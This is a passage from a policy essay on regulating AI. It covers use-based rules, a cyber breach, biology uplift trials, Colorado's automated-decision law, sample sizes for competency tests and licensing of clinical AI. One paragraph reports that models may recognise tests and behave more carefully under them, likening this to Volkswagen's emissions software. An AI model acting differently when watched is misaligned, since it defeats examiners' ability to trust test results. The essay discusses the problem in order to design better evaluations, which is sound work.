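| A small medical model misreads a clinic's records | Can require proof of competence before use | Does not apply | Does not apply |

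A cap on training, the bluntest of these rules, could have prevented the breach by stopping the model from being built, but it would also have prevented every harmless use of models that size. A threshold would have helped only if its duties covered internal tests. The EU's threshold might not have applied to a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, because the AI Act excludes research models.

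A rule on internal deployment fits the breaches best. Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model, partly because developers now change their models almost weekly. Rules for the company could cover how it runs its research and everything it builds, including what customers never see.

Supporters of use-based rules could argue that their approach covers the testing of dangerous models, since testing a model is a use of it. Governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs, whatever the purpose of the research. But a regulator couldn't tell from a model's intended use which tests are dangerous enough to need such care. It would need some other trigger, such as training compute or the result of a dangerous-capability test.

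Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, opposes "extraordinary" restrictions on AI companies, which it defines as those that act on harms that haven't happened yet, burden people who didn't directly cause the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking. A statute on how developers isolate and monitor their own tests would have none of these features, because those tests have already caused harm and a legislature could pass the law in the ordinary way. So someone could share Narayanan and Kapoor's general outlook and still want rules for what happens inside the laboratory.

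### What the biology trial found

The evidence on misuse is more mixed. Many people worry that AI could help someone with no scientific training make a biological weapon. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 153 participants that tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices do laboratory biology. They found no significant benefit.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information. Governments can make each of these harder to acquire without restricting AI, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the same precautions work against an attacker who uses a textbook.

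However, a trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect, so a finding of "no significant benefit" does not mean that AI gave no benefit. Suppose that the researchers divided the participants into two equal groups and that 20% of those without AI succeeded at a task. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual significance level, AI would have had to raise the success rate to about 40%. If AI raised the rate by half, to 30%, the trial would have missed the effect about 70% of the time.

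The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with one. In the cyber incidents, the AI did the work itself. An agent on a computer network doesn't need laboratory skills or a supplier of chemicals, so success in cybersecurity doesn't imply equally fast progress in biology.

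### Controlling access to dangerous skills

Supporters of use-based regulation propose ways to address misuse without limiting training. Stout suggests that AI providers watch for unusual patterns of use and identify high-risk users. For the most sensitive capabilities, he would consider checks like those banks use to verify their customers' identities. He doesn't claim that this approach is obviously right, but he thinks it would intervene where misuse happens.

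Suppose a provider offered three levels of access. Anyone could ask general questions about computer security, a registered company could have its own software examined for flaws, and only a few vetted specialists could use a model that carries out complete attacks on test systems. The provider would look for signs that approved users were acting outside their stated purpose, and could withdraw their access. OpenAI already runs a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, and admitted Hugging Face to it after the breach.

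Stout's proposal is only partly use-based. Someone has to measure what the model can do to decide which skills need protection, and the provider has duties before any crime takes place. Customer checks would not have prevented the July breach, because the developer was running its own model with the usual safeguards turned off.

The second part of the answer is defence. Stout argues that skills useful to attackers can also help defenders, and that defensive systems should spread widely. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that, for years, programs have searched software for flaws faster than any human can. Anyone could download these programs, but they became mainly tools of defence, partly because companies have better access to their own code than outsiders do. In a recent example, by the time OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face, the company had already begun to contain the intrusion and to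 use open-source AI models to help reconstruct what had happened.

These defences won't spread by themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could temporarily upset the balance between attack and defence, and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly protected. They also admit that the US government has invested little in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. The use-based approach therefore depends on public spending and coordination that aren't yet in place.

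Access is hardest to control for openly released models, because the developer can't check who is running a copy or stop them. Ball notes that users can often remove the safeguards with very little compute. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so controlling access to a closed model only delays determined attackers.

A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws quickly. Suppose an open model appears six months after a closed model with the same capabilities. If a software company with early access to the closed model halves the number of serious flaws in its products every two months, only an eighth will be left when attackers get the open model. If a hospital takes a year to halve the flaws in its systems, about 71% will be left, so the delay protects it much less.

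A government could instead prohibit the open release of the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this because, they argue, the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, so the restrictions would have to become harsher every year as training became cheaper. They also argue that restrictions would leave many products dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it. Computer worms exploited a similar dependence on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

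This is a strong argument against relying only on restrictions, but a weaker one against delaying the release of a model in which the developer has found a dangerous skill. The developer can still publish the parameters after a delay, but it cannot undo their publication.

### Colorado's attempt to regulate decisions

Use-based rules can also impose heavy burdens, because they apply to many more companies than a compute threshold does. If a rule about hiring software cost 50,000 employers $2,000 each, the total would be $100 million, twice the total for a rule that cost ten frontier developers $5 million each.

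Ball objects that many use-based laws require companies to complete assessments and keep records before any harm occurs, on top of their existing legal duties. He gives Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, as an example. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the act as the first in the country to regulate the use of AI in important decisions about people's lives, such as access to jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite what he called "reservations".

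The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. A company that used a covered system would have needed a risk-management programme and an annual impact assessment, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). These duties never took effect. Legislators tried and failed to amend the act in 2025, and in May 2026 they replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops them all.

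The new law applies to decisions in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). A company that uses an automated system in such a decision must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and describe the system's role. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to review the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system.

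Developers must also tell the companies that use their systems what each system is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it falls short. Individuals can't sue over breaches of these duties, but the law sets out how courts may divide the blame between the developer and the company using the system when someone sues for discrimination (National Law Review, *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*, 2026).

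Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling whole fields such as insurance or hiring as high-risk, because the tasks within them vary so much. An insurer might use AI to refuse a claim or to turn a scanned form into text. Colorado's new law partly avoids this mistake by excluding clerical uses and applying only if the system's output has more than a minimal influence on the decision and affects the result.

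The law treats general-purpose language models more awkwardly. It excludes them if nobody has configured or marketed them for these decisions and the provider's terms forbid such use. If a recruiter breaks those terms by asking an ordinary chatbot to rank applications, the law might not cover the chatbot. A rejected applicant would then be in the same position as one rejected by a specialised hiring product, but might have fewer rights.

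Businesses still consider the law burdensome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the state published its final rules. He also complained that Colorado had published no estimate of what the rules would cost. That criticism is fair, and without an estimate neither side has good evidence on whether the burden is excessive.

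Colorado adopted its AI rules on 19 November 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rules define financial services to include debt collection and loan servicing. A company that refuses a human review on the grounds that it is commercially unreasonable must give specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

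Enforcement may take much longer. xAI, which had sued over the original act, has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about 17 December, to ask a federal court to block the new act, though Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that the company might not do so. A court order of 27 April prevents the state's attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that the order also protects companies from enforcement over anything they do before then. Companies must obey the law from January, but the attorney general may never be able to pursue the earliest violations.

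Colorado's experience is a warning about broad duties that companies find hard to interpret. It is less informative about competency standards, because neither version of the law sets a level of performance that a system must reach. An employer can give proper notice, explain every rejection and offer a human review, and still use software that ranks applicants badly. Ball thinks regulators would do better to write "quantitative, objective standards" for each industry than to demand more paperwork. For hiring software, such a standard would have to define a good ranking, set an acceptable error rate and specify which applicants the test must include.

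## How could a competency standard be written and tested?

A competency standard has to be specific enough that two examiners who test the same system reach the same verdict. For an AI service that reads messages from people who feel ill and tells them what to do next, the standard has to define the job, the operating conditions, the pass mark and the comparator (the performance the system is judged against). It also has to set how much the system may do without a person checking, how to weigh minor errors against serious ones, and which changes require a new test.

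### The job, the conditions and the supervision

The definition of the job determines what counts as an error. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested a general-purpose model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. Harada argued that safety depends on the action the model recommends rather than on general language about urgency, and so limited the model's answers to ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. An examiner can mark "call an ambulance" right or wrong more easily than "this could be serious".

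The standard should also limit the job, perhaps to adults, and specify when the system must pass a case to a nurse. It needs a cap on these referrals, because otherwise a system could meet almost any error limit by answering only the easiest messages.

Operating conditions include the users' language, the quality of the images and the kinds of patient. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes estimating how often each condition occurs, then choosing or re-weighting test cases to match. Suppose a system errs on 0.5% of detailed messages and 5% of vague ones. Its error rate is 0.95% on a test in which 10% of messages are vague, but 2.3% in a service where 40% are. Re-weighting the test results is easy if someone knows the real proportions, but it adds no evidence. If the test had only ten vague messages, the error estimate for 40% of the service's messages would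 rest on those ten.

Supervision matters as much as the conditions. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, which gives the personal views of a Federation of State Medical Boards employee (Sherman, 2026), distinguishes administrative tools, tools that propose something for a person to decide, and tools that act without anyone reviewing each step. The same technology can be used in all three roles. If a system errs in 1% of cases and a nurse catches nine errors in ten, 0.1% of patients get a wrong answer. Without the nurse, 1% do. The nurse may check less carefully after seeing hundreds of correct answers, so a test of the supervised system should measure how many errors she catches.

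### Choosing the comparator

People often ask whether an AI system is "better than a human" without specifying which human, and for road deaths the choice can reverse the answer. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gives a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American traffic in 2013. That average includes drunk drivers, and alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing those crashes but leaving the mileage unchanged gives roughly 0.64 for sober drivers. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since some of those crashes would have happened without alcohol.

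| Comparator | Deaths per 100 million miles | Would a car with a rate of 0.8 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver, 1994 | 1.73 | Yes |
| Average driver, 2013 | 1.09 | Yes |
| Sober driver, 2013 (rough estimate) | 0.64 | No |
| Hypothetical driver ten times as safe as the 2013 average | 0.11 | No |

There is a good argument for using the average human as the comparator. If a car with a rate of 0.8 replaced a random sample of drivers, fewer people would die, and a regulator who required it to match the best drivers would keep worse drivers on the road. But if the car mainly replaced sober professional drivers, more people would probably die. So the regulator should ask who would otherwise do the job. In some places nobody would, and a mediocre medical system might then be better than none. A careful human is a sensible comparator when the regulator can't tell whom the system will replace,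 or when people have no choice about being exposed to it.

The human figure also has to be measured in the same way as the AI's. Americans reported 190 crashes per 100 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock also give an estimate of 382 that includes unreported crashes. If a car recorded all its own crashes and had 300 per 100 million miles, its crash rate would be 58% higher than the first human figure and 21% lower than the second. Human performance also changes over time, as the fall in deaths between 1994 and 2013 shows, so a standard should name the year its human figure comes from or provide for updates.

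### Minor and grave errors

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) because a simple percentage of correct answers shows how often a model is wrong but not how wrong its answers are.

Suppose system A sends 5% of patients to hospital unnecessarily and misses an emergency in 0.1% of cases, while system B sends 1% unnecessarily and misses an emergency in 0.5% of cases. B is right 98.5% of the time and A only 94.9%. But if a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, then per 100 patients A does 5 + (0.1 × 100) = 15 units of harm and B does 1 + (0.5 × 100) = 51. A does less harm than B whenever a missed emergency is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

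Weights like these are useful because they force the people writing a standard to state their values, but they also let a system offset a few deaths by saving many people a trip. A separate limit on grave errors prevents this trade. Harada's audit shows the need for one. Settings that made the model's answers more repeatable did not stop it from underrating urgent cases, so it could give the same dangerous advice more consistently.

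Grave errors are hard to test for because the cases in which they can occur are rare. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, an examiner needs about 300 emergencies. If one patient in 50 has an emergency, finding that many would take about 15,000 unselected patients. Adding extra emergencies to the test and re-weighting the result requires fewer cases, but the added cases have to resemble real ones. Harada's urgent set had 24 pairs of patient and symptoms. Even a perfect score on 24 independent cases would be consistent with a miss rate of almost 12%.

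### Setting a pass mark and choosing the number of cases

Suppose that a system errs with probability p on each case and that the cases are independent. The chance that it makes no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, an examiner needs enough cases for that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010), a report on testing nuclear weapons, gives the general formula, and medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three. It takes 29 cases without an error to show an error rate below 10%, 299 to show one below 1%, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1%.

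Collins (2010) calculates in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army manual, that a single error raises the number of test cases needed from 29 to 46. The same method gives an increase from 2,995 to about 4,742.

Tests of these sizes protect the public from a bad system, but a good system can also fail them. A system exactly at the table's limit of one error in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing each version of the test.

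| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% | Almost 100% |

A system twice as good as the standard requires would fail the shortest test more than three-quarters of the time, so a developer with a good product has a reason to pay for a longer one.

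The examiner should also fix the pass mark and the number of cases before starting. If the examiner plans for 2,995 cases but continues to 4,742 after seeing one error, the chance of passing a system exactly at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%, because the system has two ways to pass. Unlimited retakes would raise the chance further. If a developer could take ten fresh tests and report only the best, a system at the limit would pass at least one about 40% of the time. A public register of every attempt would make failed attempts much harder to hide.

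*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires testers to set the threshold in advance and classifies each claim as supported under stated conditions, refuted, or unresolved. For example, one error in 2,995 cases would leave unresolved whether a system meets an error limit of 1 in 1,000. The framework warns that "unresolved" doesn't mean "safe", so a regulator should not treat it as a pass. It also grades testers' independence, starting with teams that assess their own work, but notes that independence doesn't make evidence correct.

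Current test suites are often too small for strict limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight suites that check whether models produce harmful answers. Seven were large enough to rule out a harmful-answer rate of 1%, but none could rule out 0.1%, since the largest had only 2,100 prompts. A clean result is still useful to a regulator. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its rate is probably below 0.57%, and the developer could publish that figure at no extra cost.

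All these calculations assume independent cases. An examiner who writes 100 versions of each of 30 questions has 3,000 prompts but much less evidence than 3,000 separate patients would provide, because a system that gets one version of a question wrong will often get the others wrong.

### Driving 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to road deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the probability of a death in any one mile is about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing 3 by that figure gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were compared with sober drivers, the requirement without a death would be about 466 million miles.

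This shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To show that they are safer, a developer needs data on enough deaths to compare the two rates. If the cars were 20% safer, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet around 500 years. If they were 5% safer, they would have to drive 215 billion miles.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so they are easier to study. The fleet could show in about two months that its injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers, if it drove 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone. But injury rates can substitute for death rates only if the two rise and fall together, and they might not, because a car could avoid many minor collisions and still make a rare, fatal mistake at high speed.

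By the same arithmetic, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about five months, but that many cars would amount to a commercial service already exposing the public to the risk.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore the evidence a developer has before road testing begins. Suppose a car's true rate is either 1 death per 100 million miles or ten times that. The safer car has a 74% chance of driving 30 million miles without a death, and the more dangerous one has a 5% chance. If engineers were already 90% sure that the car was the safer kind, 30 million miles without a death should make them 99% sure. If they began at 50%, they would reach only 94%. This makes road testing more useful than the 275 million figure suggests, but people can still dispute whether the initial 90%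 was justified. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on initial confidence.

Mathematical proof can reduce the testing further for some software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. If programmers can prove that the program never fails on inputs that make up 99% of its use, they need to test only the remaining 1%, which takes about 30 million runs. A proof needs an exact definition of failure, though, and nobody has an exact definition of bad medical advice.

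### Exam scores and performance with users

Testers can choose enough cases and still test the wrong thing. Sherman reports that OpenEvidence, a company that makes a medical AI tool, claimed a perfect score in January 2026 on questions like those in the US medical licensing examination. But real patients don't present their problems as clearly as a well-written exam question does.

A randomised trial led by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in 2025, compared how language models performed alone with how people performed when using them. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios, and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others used any source they liked. Tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using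 them did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the participants without them. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2%.

A regulator who relied on the first of those figures would have approved a service that didn't help its users identify their condition. The models had the medical knowledge, but users often left out details the models needed and didn't always pick the right suggestion from those offered. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but someone would have to test that with users too.

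Language models do help other users, such as medical students. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed cases of joint and immune disease. Students with a language model got the main diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. Medical students probably know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a plausible answer, so a result with them doesn't apply to the public. A standard therefore has to name the intended users and require a test with people like them.

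Dangerous-capability tests face a similar problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on difficult biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. On a test about disease-causing organisms, their score rose from 0.10 to 0.41. These were tasks on a computer, and answering questions about a laboratory procedure is different from carrying it out. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit.

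Trials with people are slower than automated tests, so developers may prefer to use another model as a stand-in for the user. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict people's satisfaction with parts of a personalised research tool, and they did no better than always guessing the more common answer. Real participants may be affordable for a company selling a medical product, since 3,000 sessions at $20 each would cost $60,000. The greater difficulty is realism. Researchers can't ethically leave someone having a heart attack to an untested system, so they have to ask healthy volunteers to imagine the symptoms, which a frightened patient may describe differently.

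### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

Developers usually report benchmark scores because they are easy to produce. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of benchmarks, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. They began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced relevant benchmarks.

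About 78% of the articles defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, 32% compared the models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The rarity of uncertainty estimates and statistical tests is especially bad for regulation, because regulators can't establish that a system meets a limit from a score without a margin of error.

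Convenience causes some of these weaknesses. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks used readily available material for at least part of their test. Their example is a mathematics examination that students take without a calculator. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers. A medical examination has a similar bias if it leaves out cases without a clear answer, which doctors see every day.

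The review covers only articles published up to 2024, and when two reviewers assessed the same article, they agreed only moderately. Most of the benchmarks were designed as research tools rather than licensing tests, but their weaknesses are still a good reason for a regulator not to adopt a benchmark just because it is popular.

### Leaked questions, uneven skills and recognised tests

A model's training data may include the test questions. That data comes largely from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are available, and *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* cites evidence that scores fall quickly when researchers keep the questions out of the training data. Secret questions may stay secret for only one test if the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can record them. The examiner could run the model on separate computers, write new questions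 for each test, or use recent cases from hospitals. Each of these costs money, and new questions have to be as hard as the old ones for the results to be comparable.

The uneven abilities of AI systems are harder to deal with. Suppose a system errs on 1% of cases from a group that makes up 2% of patients, and on 0.05% of other cases. Its overall error rate is about 0.07%, which meets a limit of 0.1%, but its error rate for that group is ten times the limit. To show that the error rate is below 0.1% for each of five groups, the examiner needs about 3,000 cases without an error from every group, or 15,000 in all. Slightly rewording questions helps examiners find weak spots, since language models are sensitive to wording, but examiners can only check the groups and rewordings they think of.

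Testers can get some idea of what they have missed from how often new kinds of failure appear. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a procedure for deciding when a developer has tested enough, based on whether new cases still produce kinds of failure that existing fixes wouldn't address. An older, simpler estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good illustrates the idea. If 2,000 cases reveal 12 kinds of failure, six of them only once, the chance that the next case reveals a new kind is about 6 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3%. This estimate works only if the test cases resemble real use, and it doesn't measure how serious the next kind of failure will be.

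Some models can distinguish a test from real use, which undermines the statistics more seriously. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean cases show only how it behaves in tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, while a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, but the results would mislead an examiner in either case.

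Examiners can disguise test cases as ordinary work or mix them into real messages. They can then compare the model's error rates on obvious and disguised tests to find out whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. If the rates were 1% and 2%, they would need about 2,300 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A model that recognized the disguised cases as tests would still pass, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out a problem.

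Silent running tests a system on real cases. The system processes the same scans or messages as the staff, but nobody sees its answers until researchers compare them with the staff's decisions and what happened to the patients. This solves much of the problem with artificial questions, at no risk to patients. It works well for scans, because the image is the same whoever reads it, but badly for conversation, because the patient's next message depends on the last reply. It also can't show whether staff would follow the system's advice.

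Supervised practice fills part of that gap. The system acts, but a person reviews each decision, as doctors did in the first phase of a prescription-renewal service in Utah. Examiners then have to count the errors that the reviewer corrected as well as those that reached patients, or they will credit the system with the reviewer's work. Developers of driverless cars have the same problem when a safety driver takes over. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse afterwards whether the car would have crashed without the driver. That analysis requires judgement, and the company has an interest in the result.

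### When a change requires a new test

A developer can replace an AI system overnight after it passes a test, whereas a doctor who passes an examination remains the same person. If the standard never required a new test, the certificate would soon describe a system that no longer existed. But running a full test of 2,995 cases after every weekly update would take about 156,000 cases a year.

It makes sense to match the amount of testing to the change. A new button colour needs little checking. A new model, new instructions, access to another tool or the removal of a human reviewer could affect any answer, so the developer should have to show that performance hasn't fallen. A move to another country or a different group of patients can matter just as much, even if the software stays the same. Sherman recommends regular reviews because performance drifts as both the model and the population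 change.

Developers can save work by running the old and new versions on the same cases. If the two versions give different answers on only 40 of 3,000 cases, experts need to mark only those 40. If the new version is right on 30 of them and the old version on the other 10, the update removes 30 errors and adds 10. The experts should look closely at the 10 new errors in case any are serious. But developers who reuse the same cases for every update gradually adjust the system to them, so an examiner should keep a second set in reserve and use it occasionally.

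The company that holds the certificate may not control changes to the model its product uses. A hospital product often relies on a general-purpose model from another developer, who may change it without asking. The standard could require the product's maker to use a fixed version of the model, or to get notice of each change and enough time to test it. But a fixed version keeps its faults, including security flaws, so the rule would need an exception for urgent repairs.

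### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

Some critics think this effort goes into the wrong stage. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that regulators can't anticipate every task, tool and setting an AI system will meet, including tools not yet invented. He would concentrate on continuous, independent assessment of what systems do in the real world. Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also chairs several AI companies, including Arena, which ranks models by users' votes and could gain from demand for continuous evaluation.

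Stoica's argument is strongest against certifying a general-purpose model for everything it might do. It is weaker against a competency standard for one job, which can prohibit new tasks and tools until someone has tested them. His comparison with people also supports some testing, since we don't imprison people for being able to commit crimes, but we do stop them from driving until they pass a test. Stoica accepts this, since he wants tests before release to serve as a baseline, so the disagreement is about how much weight to give them.

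Monitoring an AI system after release quickly provides a large sample of real use. A service that answers 100,000 messages a day handles 3,000 messages from real users in about 43 minutes. But if it gives dangerous advice in one case in 100, about 30 people will have received that advice by then. A test before release could have found the same fault without exposing anyone to it.

Monitoring also depends on someone noticing the errors. Someone who took bad advice and recovered may never know it was bad. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about medical harms, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that none occurred. If users report only one error in ten, 3,000 cases without a report show only that the error rate is below about 1%, rather than 0.1%. A service can partly correct for this by having experts review a random sample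 of its answers.

Drug regulation uses both stages because neither is sufficient. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug's trials has a particular side effect, the effect could still occur in one patient in 1,000, or as many as 1,000 people if a million then take the drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators apply the rule of three even to some side effects that doctors first report after a drug goes on sale. It also warns that the rule can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is.

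The balance between testing and monitoring should depend on the harm. Monitoring suits errors that are frequent, visible and easy to correct, such as a shop's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. It is a poor substitute for testing when the first error could kill someone, and useless as the main defence against a catastrophe. Tests of a practical size can't rule out very rare disasters either, as the figures for road deaths show, so for those a regulator also needs physical safeguards and limits on what the system can control.

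For most jobs, a regulator could allow a system more autonomy as evidence of its competence grows. A medical service might run silently for 3,000 cases, work under review for the next 30,000, and then answer simple messages alone while experts check a sample. Each stage would expose more people, but only after results from the previous stage had made a serious fault seem less likely. Kalra and Paddock recommend a similar approach for driverless cars, with pilot projects, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence accumulates.

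The regulator should also set a rule in advance for stopping a system during the later stages. Suppose the limit is one error in 1,000 and experts check 10,000 answers each month. A system exactly at the limit would make ten errors a month on average. If the regulator suspended it at 16 or more, it would have about a 5% chance of being suspended in any one month. If an update doubled the error rate, the check would catch the problem in the first month about 84% of the time. A lower trigger would catch more bad updates but interrupt more good services, which would also harm patients who depend on them.

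## How could an AI system be licensed to practise medicine?

In the United States, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug or device, while state boards decide who may work as a doctor. An AI system that questions a patient and then prescribes a drug resembles both a device and a doctor. Several proposals would license such systems as a new kind of practitioner. Utah has no such licence, but since January 2026 it has let a company test AI that renews prescriptions.

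### Why device approval suits narrow tools

The FDA reviews most clinical AI as "software as a medical device". The manufacturer states what the software is for and presents evidence that it works for that purpose. This suits a tool that picks out high-risk lung lesions on scans, because the tool takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, researchers can check that answer against later biopsies, and a single company is responsible for the tool. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks like this one.

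A general-purpose language model has no single task to test. If the FDA wanted 3,000 cases for each of 500 common complaints, the developer would need 1.5 million cases, and some patients would still have combinations of illnesses that nobody had tested. Responsibility is also harder to assign. Penn LDI describes products that one company builds, another fine-tunes and a third extends with plug-ins. If such a product overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, each company can blame the others.

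Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows they are about as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. A system that can discuss any illness has no obvious predecessor. The FDA can now approve a plan for future updates in advance, so a manufacturer doesn't need a new review each time it retrains a model that reads scans. Such a plan is less useful when a product relies on another company's model and that model gains skills the product's maker never planned for.

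### From examination to discipline

Bressman and his co-authors would license clinical AI much as states license physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A system that manages high blood pressure, for example, would first have to pass "AI national board examinations", which test competencies defined in advance, such as interpreting a series of readings or choosing between drugs. A separate minimum score for each competency would work better than an average, which could let a system make up for a poor grasp of drug interactions with excellent answers about diet.

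The system would then begin a "residency" at an accredited health system with experience of AI, where clinicians would supervise its work with real patients. If it did well, it would receive a licence specifying what it may do, for which patients and how independently. The blood-pressure system might be allowed to adjust doses for most adults but required to refer pregnant women to a doctor.

Each hospital would still decide whether to use the system. Its AI committee could grant fewer privileges than the licence allows, monitor the results and switch the system off if performance fell below a set level. The history of a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, strongly justifies this local step. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients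 who developed sepsis, although the developer had reported much better performance. In an interview with Penn LDI, the health economist Alon Bergman cites this tool as a reason for every health system to measure results on its own patients.

Every year, the developer would run updated tests for each competency and report how the system had performed in practice. A digital licensing board would receive complaints and could put a system on probation, order repairs, or suspend or revoke its licence. The board would keep a public database of the systems it had disciplined, and it would have to require new tests after important updates.

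Liability would depend on the system's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions and for systems with restricted licences, while developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy in lower-risk work. This would give developers a reason not to seek more autonomy than their evidence supports. It would be less fair to supervising clinicians, who might have to pay for faults in software they can't inspect.

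The paper proposes that, ideally, a new federal board would oversee the licensing system. It also describes dividing the work among existing bodies, with the FDA assessing systems before they go on sale and state medical boards handling continuing oversight and discipline.

### A federal licence for AI that works alone

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel apply the idea to more independent systems. They define autonomous clinical AI as agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. Their argument begins with the shortage of doctors. Bergman argues that only systems that take over part of the work can close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because AI that helps existing doctors work faster can add only so much capacity. He also thinks that having each clinic see more patients could worsen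 burnout.

He gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty examination. This is stricter than the requirement for doctors, who only have to pass, and about half of whom score below the median. But today's leading systems already do very well on such questions, and high scores are weak evidence of how they perform with patients, so most of the useful evidence would have to come from the next stage.

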